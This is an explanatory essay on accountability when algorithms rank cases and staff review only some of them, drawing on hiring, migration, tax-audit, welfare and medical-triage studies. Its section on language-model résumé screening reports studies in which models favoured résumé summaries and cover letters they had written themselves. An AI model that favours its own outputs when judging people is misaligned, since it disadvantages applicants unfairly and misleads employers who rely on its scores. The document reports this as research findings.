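# Accountability when an algorithm ranks cases and staff review only some of them

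## What a two-stage decision is and what accountability means in it

In a two-stage decision, a computer model first ranks or filters a set of cases, and people then review some or all of them. Employers use this process to choose whom to interview, welfare agencies to choose which claims to investigate, and immigration departments to sort visa files. Child protection services, health insurers, universities and research funders use versions of it too. They usually do so because more cases arrive than staff can examine carefully, while a model can process all of them.

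Public bodies that work this way tend to defend it by saying that the tool does not make the final decision. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) describes this defence among migration authorities in Europe. Between 2015 and 2020, the UK Home Office used a "visa streaming" tool that sorted applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officers gave the riskier levels more scrutiny. When two campaigning organisations challenged the tool as discriminatory, the Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". It dropped the tool in August 2020, before the case was heard, so no court ruled on that defence. Applicants of certain nationalities had nonetheless waited longer and been refused more often.

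### One application from arrival to outcome

Hiring is the simplest example of the sequence. *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026), from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes one version. A candidate sends a CV or answers a chatbot's questions. The employer's system searches the application for particular words, skills or qualifications, then gives it a score that determines its rank. Candidates near the top may go on to an interview with the hiring manager. Candidates below a set threshold may receive a rejection before any recruiter has read their application.

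Suppose a thousand people apply and the recruiters have time to read a hundred applications properly. That hundred is their capacity, which means the reviewer time available in a period, or the number of cases that time covers at a stated depth of review. The cut-off, the place in the ranking below which cases get no human review, falls after the hundredth application. The applicant ranked 140th is therefore an unreviewed case. The recruiters' skill and care make no difference to this applicant, because they never open the file.

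Recall and precision measure how well such a process works. Recall is the share of cases needing action that the process, or one stage of it, finds. Precision is the share of the cases it puts forward that need action. If fifty of the thousand applicants would do the job well and thirty of them are among the top hundred, the ranking has a recall of 60% and a precision of 30%.

The score can conceal several different judgements. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of forty works on recruitment systems, separates retrieving candidates, estimating whether someone meets the stated requirements, and predicting whether either side will respond. Each has its own inputs and its own consequences when it is wrong, but a single "AI match score" combines them. A candidate might therefore rank low for lacking a qualification, or only because the model predicted no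 reply, and a recruiter who sees only the ranking cannot tell which.

Several parties have now shaped the result. The developer (the body that built the model) chose what the model measures. The deployer (the body that uses the model to decide about people, here the employer) chose to buy it, set the criteria for the vacancy and fixed the recruiters' hours. The recruiter chose among the applications ranked high enough to be reviewed.

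It is hard to say how often applicants are rejected without a person reading their application. More than thirty employers described their practice to the ICO for *Recruitment rewired* between March 2025 and January 2026, and the ICO concluded that many of those using automated recruitment were probably relying on decisions with no meaningful human involvement. The employers had volunteered, and the exercise was neither an audit nor an investigation, so it gives no rate for the economy as a whole. The ICO also told employers that when they involve people, they must do so consistently for all candidates within a hiring stage. A cut-off is hard to reconcile with that expectation, since staff read only the applications on one side of it. Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, had already raised the general problem that a process may have adequate human involvement for most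 people while automation alone decides the outcome for some.

### Four variants

Some rankings change only the order in which staff read cases, and staff still read all of them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote this property into the legal description of a class of medical software that alerts clinicians to urgent scans. Under the FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020), a device of this type "does not remove cases from a reading queue", and the ordinary standard of care remains the default for every patient. The risk to patients is delay, and the FDA listed two causes: the software may fail to move an urgent image up, or its alerts about some patients may push back the images of others.

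How much the review order matters depends on what happens after the review. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) switched AI prioritisation on or off on randomly chosen days in five English hospital trusts and analysed 93,326 chest X-rays. Prioritisation cut the median wait for a radiology report from 47 hours to 34.1. The median wait for a CT scan was 53 days in both groups, and the time to a lung cancer diagnosis did not differ significantly (44 days against 46). The trial team's likely explanation is that the reports did not arrive early enough to affect later steps, because the hospitals had little capacity to report immediately and arrange the next test. On this account, the wait for a scanner appointment delayed patients more than their place in the reading queue did.

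The order in which cases are ranked can also affect how closely staff examine them. After Brexit, the UK's settlement scheme for European residents used automated sorting to send complex files to more senior caseworkers. The European Commission has treated such case allocation as low risk, reasoning that an official who receives an unsuitable file will pass it on. Palmiotto doubts this, and the visa streaming episode supports her, because people decided every application but treated some with more suspicion than others.

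The hiring example belongs to a second variant, the shortlist, in which the employer rejects the remaining candidates without reading their applications. This rejection need not be automated. Recruiters may work down the list until they fill the post and never reach the applicant ranked 140th, who is still rejected. Errors below the cut-off are also hard to notice because nobody opens the files that would reveal them.

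With a flag, by contrast, a high score starts an investigation. Since 2019 the Home Office has used a tool that sorts couples who register to marry into red and green categories to detect sham marriages. Officials followed up couples in the red category with interviews and home visits, or delayed the wedding for up to seventy days. Couples in the green category avoided that scrutiny. The rules for ETIAS, the European Union's travel authorisation system for visitors who need no visa, work similarly. The system issues the authorisation if the automated checks produce no hit, and the application goes to an official only if they do.

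The last variant is a default recommendation, which the model attaches to each case and which staff may accept or override. An override is a reviewer's decision that departs from the score's recommendation. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, use the phrase "algorithm-in-the-loop" for decisions that a model informs and a person makes. For example, judges in Kentucky and Virginia received risk assessments of defendants awaiting trial, often overrode recommendations to release them, and relied on the tool less as time went on. The better-known worry is the opposite problem, automation bias, which is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it. A reviewer with this bias will confirm recommendations that a careful reading would have overturned.

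Real systems mix these forms. A welfare agency may flag claims, rank the flagged ones, and have investigators work down the list until the end of the month.

### Who is harmed when nobody looks

In hiring, a high rank is an advantage, so a missing review harms the good candidate below the cut-off. In a fraud inquiry, a high rank is a burden. A claimant whom the model ranks low and no investigator contacts has lost nothing, but a claimant at the top needs a careful human review because they may be accused on the basis of a score. Palmiotto illustrates how severe the harm can be with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. A risk-scoring system did not itself make the decisions, yet accusations of fraud put thousands of families into debt and led the authorities to take more than a thousand children into care.

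Some cases involve both interests. If a child protection service ranks reports of suspected neglect, a wrongly high score exposes parents to an investigation, and a wrongly low one may leave a child in danger. More human review at the top of the ranking would protect the parents but would not help a child whose report falls below the cut-off. A requirement to put a human in the process is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which end of the ranking the human reviews.

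*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes Canada's visitor visa system, drawing on the government's own impact assessment. The system sorts files into tiers by complexity and automates only some favourable eligibility findings. Officers still screen those applicants for admissibility and make every refusal. They do not know the sorting rules or see the system's analysis, which should protect them from automation bias. It also means that an officer can give reasons for a refusal, but cannot explain why that file needed an officer's eligibility assessment when another applicant was found eligible automatically.

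### Accountability in the narrow sense

In political speech, "accountability" can mean almost any kind of good conduct. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens (2007) proposed a narrower meaning that one can check for. An actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation. The forum can be a superior, a parliament, a court, an audit office, a professional tribunal or a journalist. The consequences may be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as bad publicity. They need not follow in every case, but for Bovens they must be possible, because that possibility distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information.

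The definition covers several relationships in the example of the thousand job applications. The recruiter answers to a manager for the hundred files. The employer answers to the ICO for its use of personal data, and to a court if a candidate sues. The developer may answer only to the employer, as its customer. The definition also lets us ask who must explain each part of the process, and to whom. It could easily turn out that nobody has to explain to any forum why there are a hundred review places.

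Bovens distinguishes accountability from transparency and control, which people often confuse with it. Transparency gives a forum information, but does not by itself ensure that anyone scrutinises it. Canada published its impact assessment of the visa system with an expert review, yet the applicants whose Reddit posts Das and colleagues studied were still comparing refusal letters to work out what had gone wrong. One post concerned a traveller with a four-hour layover whose refusal cited insufficient funds. The Reddit posts cannot show how many applicants are in this position, but they do show that a refused person can lack a usable reason even when an assessment has been published. Control includes directing conduct in advance, as when an employer orders recruiters to read exactly a hundred files. Accountability requires someone to justify that number afterwards.

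*Hey SyRI, tell me about algorithmic accountability*, a study of a Dutch welfare-fraud system, uses a definition of accountability in which the actor has to explain an algorithmic system. That seems too narrow for ranked decisions, because even a perfect explanation of the score would leave out the staffing decision that set the cut-off at a hundred and how long the recruiters spent on each file.

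### Causation, blame and liability

Accountability concerns who must answer for an outcome, which is a separate matter from who caused it. A team leader who moves a recruiter to another vacancy might halve the number of files staff can read to fifty, so nobody reads the application ranked 70th. The transfer is then a cause of that applicant's rejection, though it may have been sensible. A forum needs such facts before it can judge. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Olsen, who lists "assigning causality and responsibility" as one part of the work, alongside applying standards to the conduct and being able to sanction it.

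Blame adds a moral judgement about a person's share in a wrong. Bovens's example is the frauds at Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. The director ordered secret accounts, the head of the financial department condoned the unofficial deposits, and a statistician merely collected and processed data. All three worked at Eurostat, but it would be unjust to blame them equally.

Legal liability depends on what the law attaches to whom, so an organisation can be accountable for a decision without being liable for it. When Bovens wrote, most European countries gave public bodies immunity from criminal prosecution. A ministry there could owe parliament a full account of a disastrous ranking system even though no criminal court could convict it. Civil and administrative courts, however, can often hold an organisation liable without working out which official did what. This avoids what Bovens calls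 the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an organisation's conduct that an outsider can hardly trace each person's part. Two-stage decisions involve even more people, because the developer is usually outside the organisation.

### Audit, contestation and the human who decides

A forum needs facts to judge a decision, and an audit is one way to obtain them. An audit is a systematic check of a process against a stated standard, preferably by people who did not make the decisions under examination. The chest X-ray trial included something close to an audit. Expert reviewers re-examined 26,505 of the 28,261 images on which the software and the radiology reports disagreed, and recommended referral for suspected lung cancer in 672 cases. But re-reading disagreements cannot find errors that the software and the radiologist share. Woznitza and colleagues also report 33 cancer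 patients whose X-rays the software and the radiologist had both classed as normal. Their median wait for a diagnosis was 177 days, compared with 38 days for patients where both had reported an abnormality.

The hospitals could learn later who had cancer, but an employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have done the job. This is called the selective labels problem, and it arises when outcomes are recorded only for cases someone acted on. An auditor who relies on the employer's records will see outcomes for the interviewed candidates but not for the rest.

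Contestation is a challenge by the affected person to a decision, its data or its reasons, with a real chance of changing the result. According to the ICO, a UK jobseeker who faces a decision made without real human involvement can ask how the employer reached it, give their side, and request that a person review it. A successful challenge can correct one rejection without changing a pattern that runs across thousands of cases. An audit may uncover that pattern but leave all the past rejections in place.

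Regulators often hope that a person inside the process will provide much of this accountability. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) define a human in the loop as an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision. They use this definition because it matches how regulators tend to think, but warn that it is misleading because many other people also affect how an algorithmic system behaves. They also distinguish the jobs this person might have, including correcting errors, giving reasons, protecting the dignity of the person affected and bearing accountability. A reviewer equipped for one of these jobs may be unable to do another.

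The recruiter in the example chose whom to interview from a hundred applications, but did not choose which hundred to read, how the model weighed a missing qualification, or that there would be time to read only a hundred. Those last three choices all contributed to the rejection of the applicant in place 140. So when an organisation says that a human decides, it is unclear which parts of the outcome that human decided.

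## How the ranking and the number of review places settle most cases

Some cases that need action fall below the cut-off, as the application ranked 140th did in the hiring example. How many do so depends on the ranking and on the number of review places. A short formula gives the result for the whole process:

*recall of the whole process = recall of the ranking at the cut-off × share that reviewers recognise*

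The first term is the share of the cases needing action that rank above the cut-off. The second is the share of those cases that reviewers recognise as needing action. The formula is exact as long as the organisation measures recognition on the cases its reviewers receive. A training exercise full of obvious cases would give too high a figure.

In *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, Grossman and Cormack (2021) apply the same multiplication to lawsuits, where lawyers must find the relevant documents in a large electronic collection. Suppose a keyword search keeps 70% of the relevant documents, a software tool then finds 80% of those, and lawyers recognise 75% of what the tool passes on. Together, the three stages find only 42% of the relevant documents. Grossman and Cormack complain that vendors quote only the software's recall. They estimate that the software alone would need a recall of perhaps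 85% to 95% for the whole search to reach 70% to 80%.

### A worked example

Suppose an agency receives 1,000 cases, of which 100 need action. Its staff have 100 hours, enough for 200 reviews of 30 minutes each. The model ranks the cases, and the top 200 contain 70 of the 100 that need action. Reviewers recognise 80% of those 70, so they find 56. They review the other 14 but don't recognise them, and nobody reviews the remaining 30. The numbers are invented, but they make it possible to compare ways of improving the process.

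| Arrangement | Staff hours | Cases needing action among those reviewed | Share recognised | Found | Seen and missed | Never seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 reviews of 30 minutes | 100 | 70 | 80% | 56 | 14 | 30 |
| 200 reviews by perfect reviewers | 100 | 70 | 100% | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| 400 reviews of 15 minutes | 100 | 88 | 65% | 57 | 31 | 12 |
| 400 reviews of 30 minutes | 200 | 88 | 80% | 70 | 18 | 12 |

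Better reviewers would find at most 14 more cases. Even reviewers who never made a mistake would find only 70, because the other 30 lie below the cut-off. Anyone who divides the blame for the 44 missed cases will have to treat those 30 differently from the 14 that a reviewer read.

The ranking is still very useful. If staff reviewed 200 cases in arbitrary order, they could expect 20 to need action and would find 16 of them. The agency could therefore truthfully say that its model more than triples the number of cases found and has a recall of 70%. It would be wrong to say that the process finds 70% of the cases that need action, since it finds 56%.

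Doubling the number of places without adding staff makes little difference to the total number of cases found. The top 400 contain 88 of the 100 cases, but each review now lasts 15 minutes. If the time pressure lowers recognition to 65%, reviewers find about 57 cases. If recognition falls below about 64%, they find fewer than before. At 65%, they find about 11 fewer cases among the top 200 and about 12 more among the next 200. A manager who shortens the reviews therefore shifts some of the risk of being missed from the next 200 people to the top 200, even though the recall figure in the annual report hardly changes.

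Paying for 200 hours instead of 100 raises the total to about 70, the same as perfect reviewing. Extra hours add less and less because the model has already moved most of the likely cases to the top. About 35% of the first 200 cases need action, compared with 9% of the next 200 and 2% of the last 600.

### More places or a better model

An agency that wants to find more cases can pay for more review places or for a more accurate model. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) compares these options using German records on 274,515 jobseekers. When people first register, employment offices in many countries try to identify who is likely to stay unemployed for a long time, so that they can offer help early. In the German data, about 15% of unemployment spells lasted more than a year.

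The researchers trained a model to predict how long each person would be out of work. An office that screened the top 10% of its ranking would reach 28% of the people who became long-term unemployed, and screening the top 25% would reach 56%. To reach three quarters of them, the office would have to screen about 40% of all jobseekers, although only 15% were at risk. These figures correspond to the first term of the formula, so they do not account for caseworkers failing to recognise some of the at-risk people they see. The ranking in the worked example, which places 70% of the cases in the top 20%, is much better than this one.

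Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues express the choice as a ratio:

*prediction-access ratio = gain in recall from slightly more places ÷ gain in recall from a slightly better model*

R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the model explains, measures the model's quality. A ratio of 2 means that adding one percentage point of review capacity lets the office find twice as many additional people as raising R² by one percentage point. The office should then buy more review places unless a percentage point of capacity costs more than twice as much as a percentage point of R².

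Using a simplified mathematical model in which outcomes and errors follow a normal distribution, they prove that the ratio is at least 1 under the conditions in which most such programmes operate. These conditions include any R² between 0.15 and 0.85, when the office can screen no more people than are at risk and between 3% and 50% of the population is at risk. The German model had an R² of 0.15, and the results from the real data broadly agreed with the theory.

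There are two exceptions. A small improvement to the model helps a lot when the model explains almost nothing, or when it is almost perfect and the number of places equals the number of people at risk. Costs can also reverse the advice, since a software update may be cheap while a caseworker must be paid every year. The analysis also assumes that unnecessary screening does no harm, which is reasonable for an offer of job counselling but not for a fraud investigation.

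The number of review places also limits how many cases an agency can find. If the agency in the worked example had only 50 places, it could find at most 50 of the 100 cases, even with a perfect ranking and perfect reviewers.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues also tried a much simpler model, a decision tree with four levels of questions that fits on one page. It reached between 1% and 8% fewer of the people at risk than the complex model did, and an office could make up the difference by adding review places. This trade-off is attractive for accountability because caseworkers, courts and jobseekers can all follow the tree.

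### Choices that come before the first review

Before a reviewer opens a file, people have already decided how many staff will review cases, what the score predicts, which past cases the model learns from and where the cut-off falls. A developer may make some of these decisions, and a ministry, a manager or a finance department may make the others. The record of an individual case seldom includes these decisions.

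US tax audits show how much depends on a model's target variable, which is the thing it predicts. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, can examine very few returns. According to Stanford HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers*, the IRS audited about 780,000 of the more than 148 million returns filed for the tax year 2014, a rate of 0.54%, so selection matters far more than in the worked example.

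The IRS does not record taxpayers' race or use it to select returns, but *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the agency audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The paper traces much of the gap among people claiming the earned income tax credit, a benefit for low earners, to the IRS's decision to prioritize finding people who overclaimed refundable credits, which the government pays even to people who owe no tax. If the IRS instead aimed at total underreported tax, while auditing the same number of these claimants, a smaller share of those audited would be Black and the audits would uncover more noncompliance. Each audit would also cost more, since more of them would concern business income and deductions.

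The IRS therefore has to consider its staff when it chooses a target. Procedurally Taxing's *Racial Disparities in IRS Audits* lists employees' limited expertise and the cost of audits among the constraints that Elzayn and colleagues identify. An agency whose auditors mostly check credit claims by mail has a practical reason to keep ranking taxpayers by those claims.

Two prediction targets that sound alike can still produce different lists. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) compared models that predict whether a taxpayer underreports with models that predict the amount underreported. Predicting the amount moved audits substantially towards people with high incomes and raised more revenue. Auditors could do the same work under either model, but they would be auditing different taxpayers.

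In a similar case, many US health systems use a commercial score to fill the limited places in programmes of extra care for patients with complex needs. The score predicted future medical spending as a stand-in for need. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes Obermeyer and colleagues' finding that Black patients had less access to care and so generated lower costs, which made them less likely to enter the programme than equally sick white patients. A clinician who carefully reviewed the patients at the top of the list would not see the sicker patients whom the score had placed lower.

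Training data is also a problem because outcomes take time to appear. To imitate an employment office that starts using a model in 2015, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues trained theirs on people who became unemployed in 2010 and 2011, since they needed to follow each spell of unemployment for up to two years to see how long it lasted. A real office would likewise rank today's jobseekers by the patterns of an earlier labour market.

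### Where to put the cut-off

In the worked example, the number of review hours available determines the cut-off. In many other systems, the model flags people above a certain score, and those people or the staff responsible for them decide whether to act. For example, a hospital might invite high-risk patients to a screening appointment. Some of them will not come, and some patients who were not invited will ask for one.

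*Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) models this arrangement mathematically. Its main illustration has 100 people and 20 places. Each person has a 10% chance of requesting a place unprompted and a 60% chance if the system flags them. The benefit of serving a person ranges evenly from 0 to 1, and the algorithm ranks everyone perfectly. If requests exceed places, the service allocates the places at random among the people who asked.

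Flagging the top 10 people produces 15 requests on average, so five places stay empty. Flagging the top 20 produces 20 requests and fills every place. Stopping there may not be best, because eight of those 20 requests come from people the system did not flag, whose average benefit is only 0.4, compared with 0.9 for the flagged. Low-value requests crowd out high-value ones, an effect Chan and colleagues call cannibalization.

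Flagging the top 30 reduces the crowding out. It produces 25 requests, seven of them from unflagged people, and raises the total benefit from 14.0 to 14.2. With the top 40 the total falls back to 14.0, because the additional people flagged have less to gain. The gain from flagging the top 30 is tiny, but flagging only the top 10 leaves five places empty and cuts the total to 9.75. The best cut-off also depends on capacity. With 40 places the service should flag the top 60 people, and with 10 places the top 30.

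Chan and colleagues prove that, in this model, the service should always flag enough people to fill its places, and should flag more when doing so raises the average benefit of a filled place. If nobody can get a place without a flag, this rule means filling the places from the top of the ranking. This applies in the worked example, where staff read strictly down the list. Crowding out would begin if complaints or requests from managers took up some of the 200 reviews.

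More benefit was at stake in a simulation that Chan and colleagues based on data from a sepsis warning system in eight New York hospitals. Commonly used cut-offs lost up to 40% of the benefit that the best cut-off achieved. A model with an AUC of 0.806 also delivered up to 22.8% more benefit than one with a higher AUC of 0.826. AUC measures how well a model ranks cases across all possible cut-offs, but a hospital uses only some of them, and a model can be better at those while being worse overall. A buyer who compares products only by AUC may therefore choose the wrong one. Nobody has yet confirmed the size of these effects in a working hospital.

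### An audit of a reading order

Some developers try to avoid a cut-off by proposing only a reading order. Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritize, Don't Decide*, audited a CV sorter of this kind. It runs on a Dutch national platform for academic vacancies, and some of the auditors work for the platform. A hiring committee uploads the vacancy and the CVs, then labels a few CVs as relevant or irrelevant. The tool learns from these labels, re-sorts the CVs after each new label and deletes the model when the session ends. It does not learn from past hiring decisions, so it cannot copy the preferences of earlier committees.

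Real CVs with known correct answers are hard to obtain, so the auditors had a language model write 300 for a real assistant professor post, half of them relevant by design. A committee reading in the tool's order would find 95% of the relevant CVs after reading 49% of the pile. It would have to read 95% of the pile in arbitrary order, or 63% in the order the tool gave before it had any labels. The best possible result was 47.5%, which is 95% of the relevant half.

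The auditors then discovered that their test was too easy. The language model had written longer CVs for stronger candidates. Every CV in the top group was longer than every CV outside it, so sorting by length alone put all 75 of the best candidates first. This made some of the auditors' accuracy figures meaningless. The tool still did better than sorting by length on one measure, because a reviewer would have to read 64% of the pile sorted by length to find 95% of the relevant CVs.

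They generated a new set with a target of 700 to 800 words per CV. The tool again came close to the best possible result, needing 48.2% of the pile after 24 labels. But removing one proxy had made another more powerful. Counting how often a CV mentioned the publication venues named in the vacancy now separated strong candidates from weak ones almost perfectly. A committee that saw only the sorted list could not have told whether the tool was measuring merit or counting venue names.

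A button that suggested which CV to label next caused a different problem. At first it picked the CV the model was least certain about, a common technique for training a model with few labels. In simulations with 120 labels, only 22 of the CVs it picked were relevant. The committee had to read all 120 and still needed at least 121 more relevant CVs to find 95% of them, so even with a perfect ranking of the rest, it would have had to read 241 of the 300 CVs. In total it had to read 81.7% of the pile, compared with 69.1% with random labelling and 65.3% with no labels. The developers have since changed the button to suggest CVs from across the range of scores.

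These results probably overstate how well the tool would perform in practice. When the auditors reduced the share of relevant CVs to 10%, as in the worked example, a committee following the ranking would have reached 95% of them after reading 16% of the pile. Few real processes are likely to come near that, since real applicants do not follow a rubric. The German unemployment figures are a better indication of how a ranking performs on untidy cases. The audit also involved no human judgement, so it did not test whether a committee would follow the proposed order or how long the reading would take.

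The benefit the developers describe is also in tension with their reason for considering the tool safe, which is that the committee still reads everything. A committee that reads everything gets to the promising candidates sooner but saves no reading. It saves half the reading only if it stops halfway, and the reading order then becomes a shortlist with a cut-off.

### When a language model does the ranking

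Many employers now ask a general-purpose language model to assess applications without adapting it to the task. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* that few studies measure whether these assessments are valid. Outsiders rarely have a large set of résumés that has a known correct ranking and was not in the models' training data. Researchers have more often tested consistency by changing something that should not matter and checking whether the result changes.

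A model's assessment of a candidate often depends on more than the candidate's qualifications. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) gave four models 210 résumés for 14 jobs and asked for the assessment in six different forms. Numerical scores generally separated better-qualified from less-qualified versions of a résumé more reliably than pass-or-fail answers did. When a model had to choose between two candidates, their order affected its choice. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) kept the evidence of competence the same and varied the wording, layout and polish. Across six test conditions with open models, being able to identify stronger candidates did not guarantee that a model would decide consistently about the same candidate. The choice of model also matters. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026),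 three language models reached different final judgements on 39% of résumés.

Applicants also use language models, which can give some of them an advantage. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés written by people before such tools were common. They had several models rewrite the summary at the top of each résumé, using the facts in the rest of it. Each model then compared its own summary with the human one. After adjustment for measurable features of writing quality, the larger models showed a self-preference of 67% to 82%. This is the difference between two probabilities, so 82% means the model picked its own version about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%. In the comparisons that human readers also judged, the models chose their own summaries even when those readers thought the human version was better.

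Xu and colleagues also simulated a shortlist. Five candidates each had two résumés, one with a summary written by a human and one with a summary written by the screening model, and the ten résumés competed for four interviews. Averaged over three models, the résumés with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. The models in this study, such as GPT-4o, are now well behind the best available. Simple measures also reduced the bias. Telling GPT-4o to ignore who had written the text reduced its preference for its own writing from 82% to 61%, and letting it vote alongside two small models reduced it to 30%.

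A newer study found smaller effects under more realistic conditions. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had eleven models write cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of those models score them, while the CVs stayed the same. The screening models clearly favoured letters from some writing models over others when they saw only the letters, but the differences shrank when they also saw the CVs. With the CV included, self-preference was strongest in DeepSeek V4 Flash and practically absent in Claude Haiku 4.5.

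To measure the effect on a shortlist, Pagan and colleagues ranked the candidates by CV alone, marked the top 25 for each job, and then added the letters. In the worst combination, the stronger candidates used a small free model that runs on a laptop and the weaker ones used a model that the screeners rated highly. This difference in tools alone pushed 1.8 of the 25 stronger candidates out of the top half. But about 8% of the stronger candidates, or two in 25, lost their place even when everyone used the same writing tool, which Pagan and colleagues attribute to noise in the scores. For most applicants, ordinary noise is therefore at least as great a danger as the wrong tool, and an employer who sees only the top of the list will not notice either problem.

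Gao and Jiang (2026), in *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, examined this noise by running the same screening several times. They constructed 600 pairs of résumés and job postings and tested two procedures with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In the first, the model scored the match in a single request and passed the application to human review if the score reached 0.75. In the second, two AI agents, one representing the employer and one the candidate, exchanged messages.

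Most of the clearly strong applications passed and the clearly weak ones failed, whichever procedure Gao and Jiang used. The instability was among 191 borderline applications, which they screened three times. With a single request and a cut-off of 0.75, hardly any of these passed, so only two had mixed results (passing in some runs and failing in others) under GPT-5.5 and five under Opus 4.7. When they lowered the cut-off to let through about as many as the two-agent procedure did, the same stored scores produced 15 and 14 mixed cases. The two-agent procedure produced 28 and 21. So at these higher pass rates, between 7% and 15% of the borderline applicants would have reached a human reviewer on one run and missed out on another.

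Changing the procedure affected which applications passed more than repeating it did. With GPT-5.5, the two procedures passed similar numbers of applications overall. Among borderline applications, 43 passed all three runs with a single request and 36 passed all three with two agents, but only 24 did so under both procedures. The study used invented applicants and has no data on job performance, so it cannot show which procedure made better selections. An employer who monitored only the number of people sent to recruiters would not have noticed that the procedures selected many different people.

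## The time, information and authority reviewers are given

One assumption in the worked example was that reviewers miss more when they have less time for each case. How well people review depends partly on whether their employer gives them enough time to read the file, enough information to test the score, and enough authority to reject it. An organisation can assign a reviewer to every high-scoring case without providing any of these.

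### When the work exceeds the hours

Staff can review every case properly only if this inequality holds:

*number of cases × reviewer time per case ≤ reviewer time available*

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) defines the supervisory load as the number of cases multiplied by the time per case. That time covers a review at the depth the organisation requires and any work that follows from it, such as drafting a reasoned rejection. In the paper's worked example, 1,000 cases at 30 minutes each would take 500 hours, and the agency has 100 hours available.

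An agency without enough staff time to review every case thoroughly must either review fewer cases or spend less time on each. With 100 hours for 1,000 cases, for example, it can review 200 for half an hour each and leave 800 unread, or review all 1,000 for six minutes each. A ranking helps with the first option by determining which 200 cases are reviewed. Under the second option, the lack of depth is harder for outsiders to notice because every case still officially receives a human review.

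An organisation may not notice that rushed reviewers are missing more errors, because its records contain only the errors they caught. Suppose 10% of cases contain an error and reviewers catch 80% of them. Among 1,000 cases, they catch 80 errors and miss 20. If the caseload doubles to 2,000 and the rush cuts detection to 50%, they catch 100 and miss 100. A manager who counts only the caught errors would conclude that the reviewers had become more productive.

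Hiring more reviewers is the obvious remedy, and Naito's main result concerns its limits. The result is theoretical. Naito describes the inequality as an uncalibrated hypothesis and did not estimate it from the records of any institution. If the load grows by a constant percentage each year while hiring adds a constant number of hours, the load eventually exceeds capacity, however large the initial margin. The overload begins after *t* years, where *t* solves

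*(1 + g)^t = s × (1 + a × t)*

Here *g* is the annual growth of the load, *s* is the initial capacity divided by the initial load, and *a* is the capacity added each year as a share of the initial capacity.

An agency that starts with twice the hours it needs, and whose load grows by 30% a year, runs out of hours after 2.6 years if it doesn't hire. If it adds a tenth of its original staff every year, it lasts 3.9 years, and if it adds a fifth, about five and a half. Tools that make each review faster by a fixed factor also only delay the overload. Naito calculates that, at this growth rate and with no hiring, even a permanent 95% cut in the load would delay it by only 11.4 years.

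Slowing the growth of the load helps more, because halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time remaining. A large preprint server for scientific papers tried something similar in 2026, when it limited each person to two submissions a month. An agency could also keep up by increasing its capacity at the same percentage rate as its load, but it would have to hire more people each year than it did the year before.

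The argument depends on whether the load compounds. Naito limits it to fields where anyone can submit and no mechanical check can establish that a submission is correct, such as patent applications and court filings. Job applications seem similar, since a language model can write a cover letter in seconds. By contrast, extra staff may be enough in a hospital whose staff treat a limited number of patients. The evidence of growth is suggestive but patchy. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press attributed the surge to AI-assisted drafting. One month's surge does not show that growth will continue at that rate for years.

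### What patent examiners do with fewer hours

The US Patent and Trademark Office provides unusually good evidence about depth of review because it gives examiners fewer hours per application each time it promotes them. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used this rule to study more than a million applications that about 9,000 examiners decided between 2002 and 2012. No model ranked these applications, and an examiner reviewed every one.

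The table shows the hours the office allowed in one of its simplest and one of its most complex fields, and how much more often the same examiner granted patents after each promotion.

| Examiner's pay grade | Hours per application, compound tools | Hours per application, artificial intelligence | Grant rate compared with GS-7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – |
| GS-9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | +3.8 points |
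| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | +7.7 points |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | +11.5 points |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | +14.8 points |
| GS-13, partial signing authority | 11.0 | 25.3 | +16.8 points |
| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | +18.6 points |

Because the study follows individual examiners through their careers, the rise in grant rates cannot simply mean that lenient people get promoted. Easier applications are also an unlikely cause, because supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical unit. Experience explains some of the rise. When Frakes and Wasserman accounted for years of service, the difference in grant rate between the lowest and highest grades fell from 18.6 percentage points to 10.3. The last two promotions also let examiners sign off some or all of their own work, but the grant rate had already risen at earlier promotions that did not change supervision.

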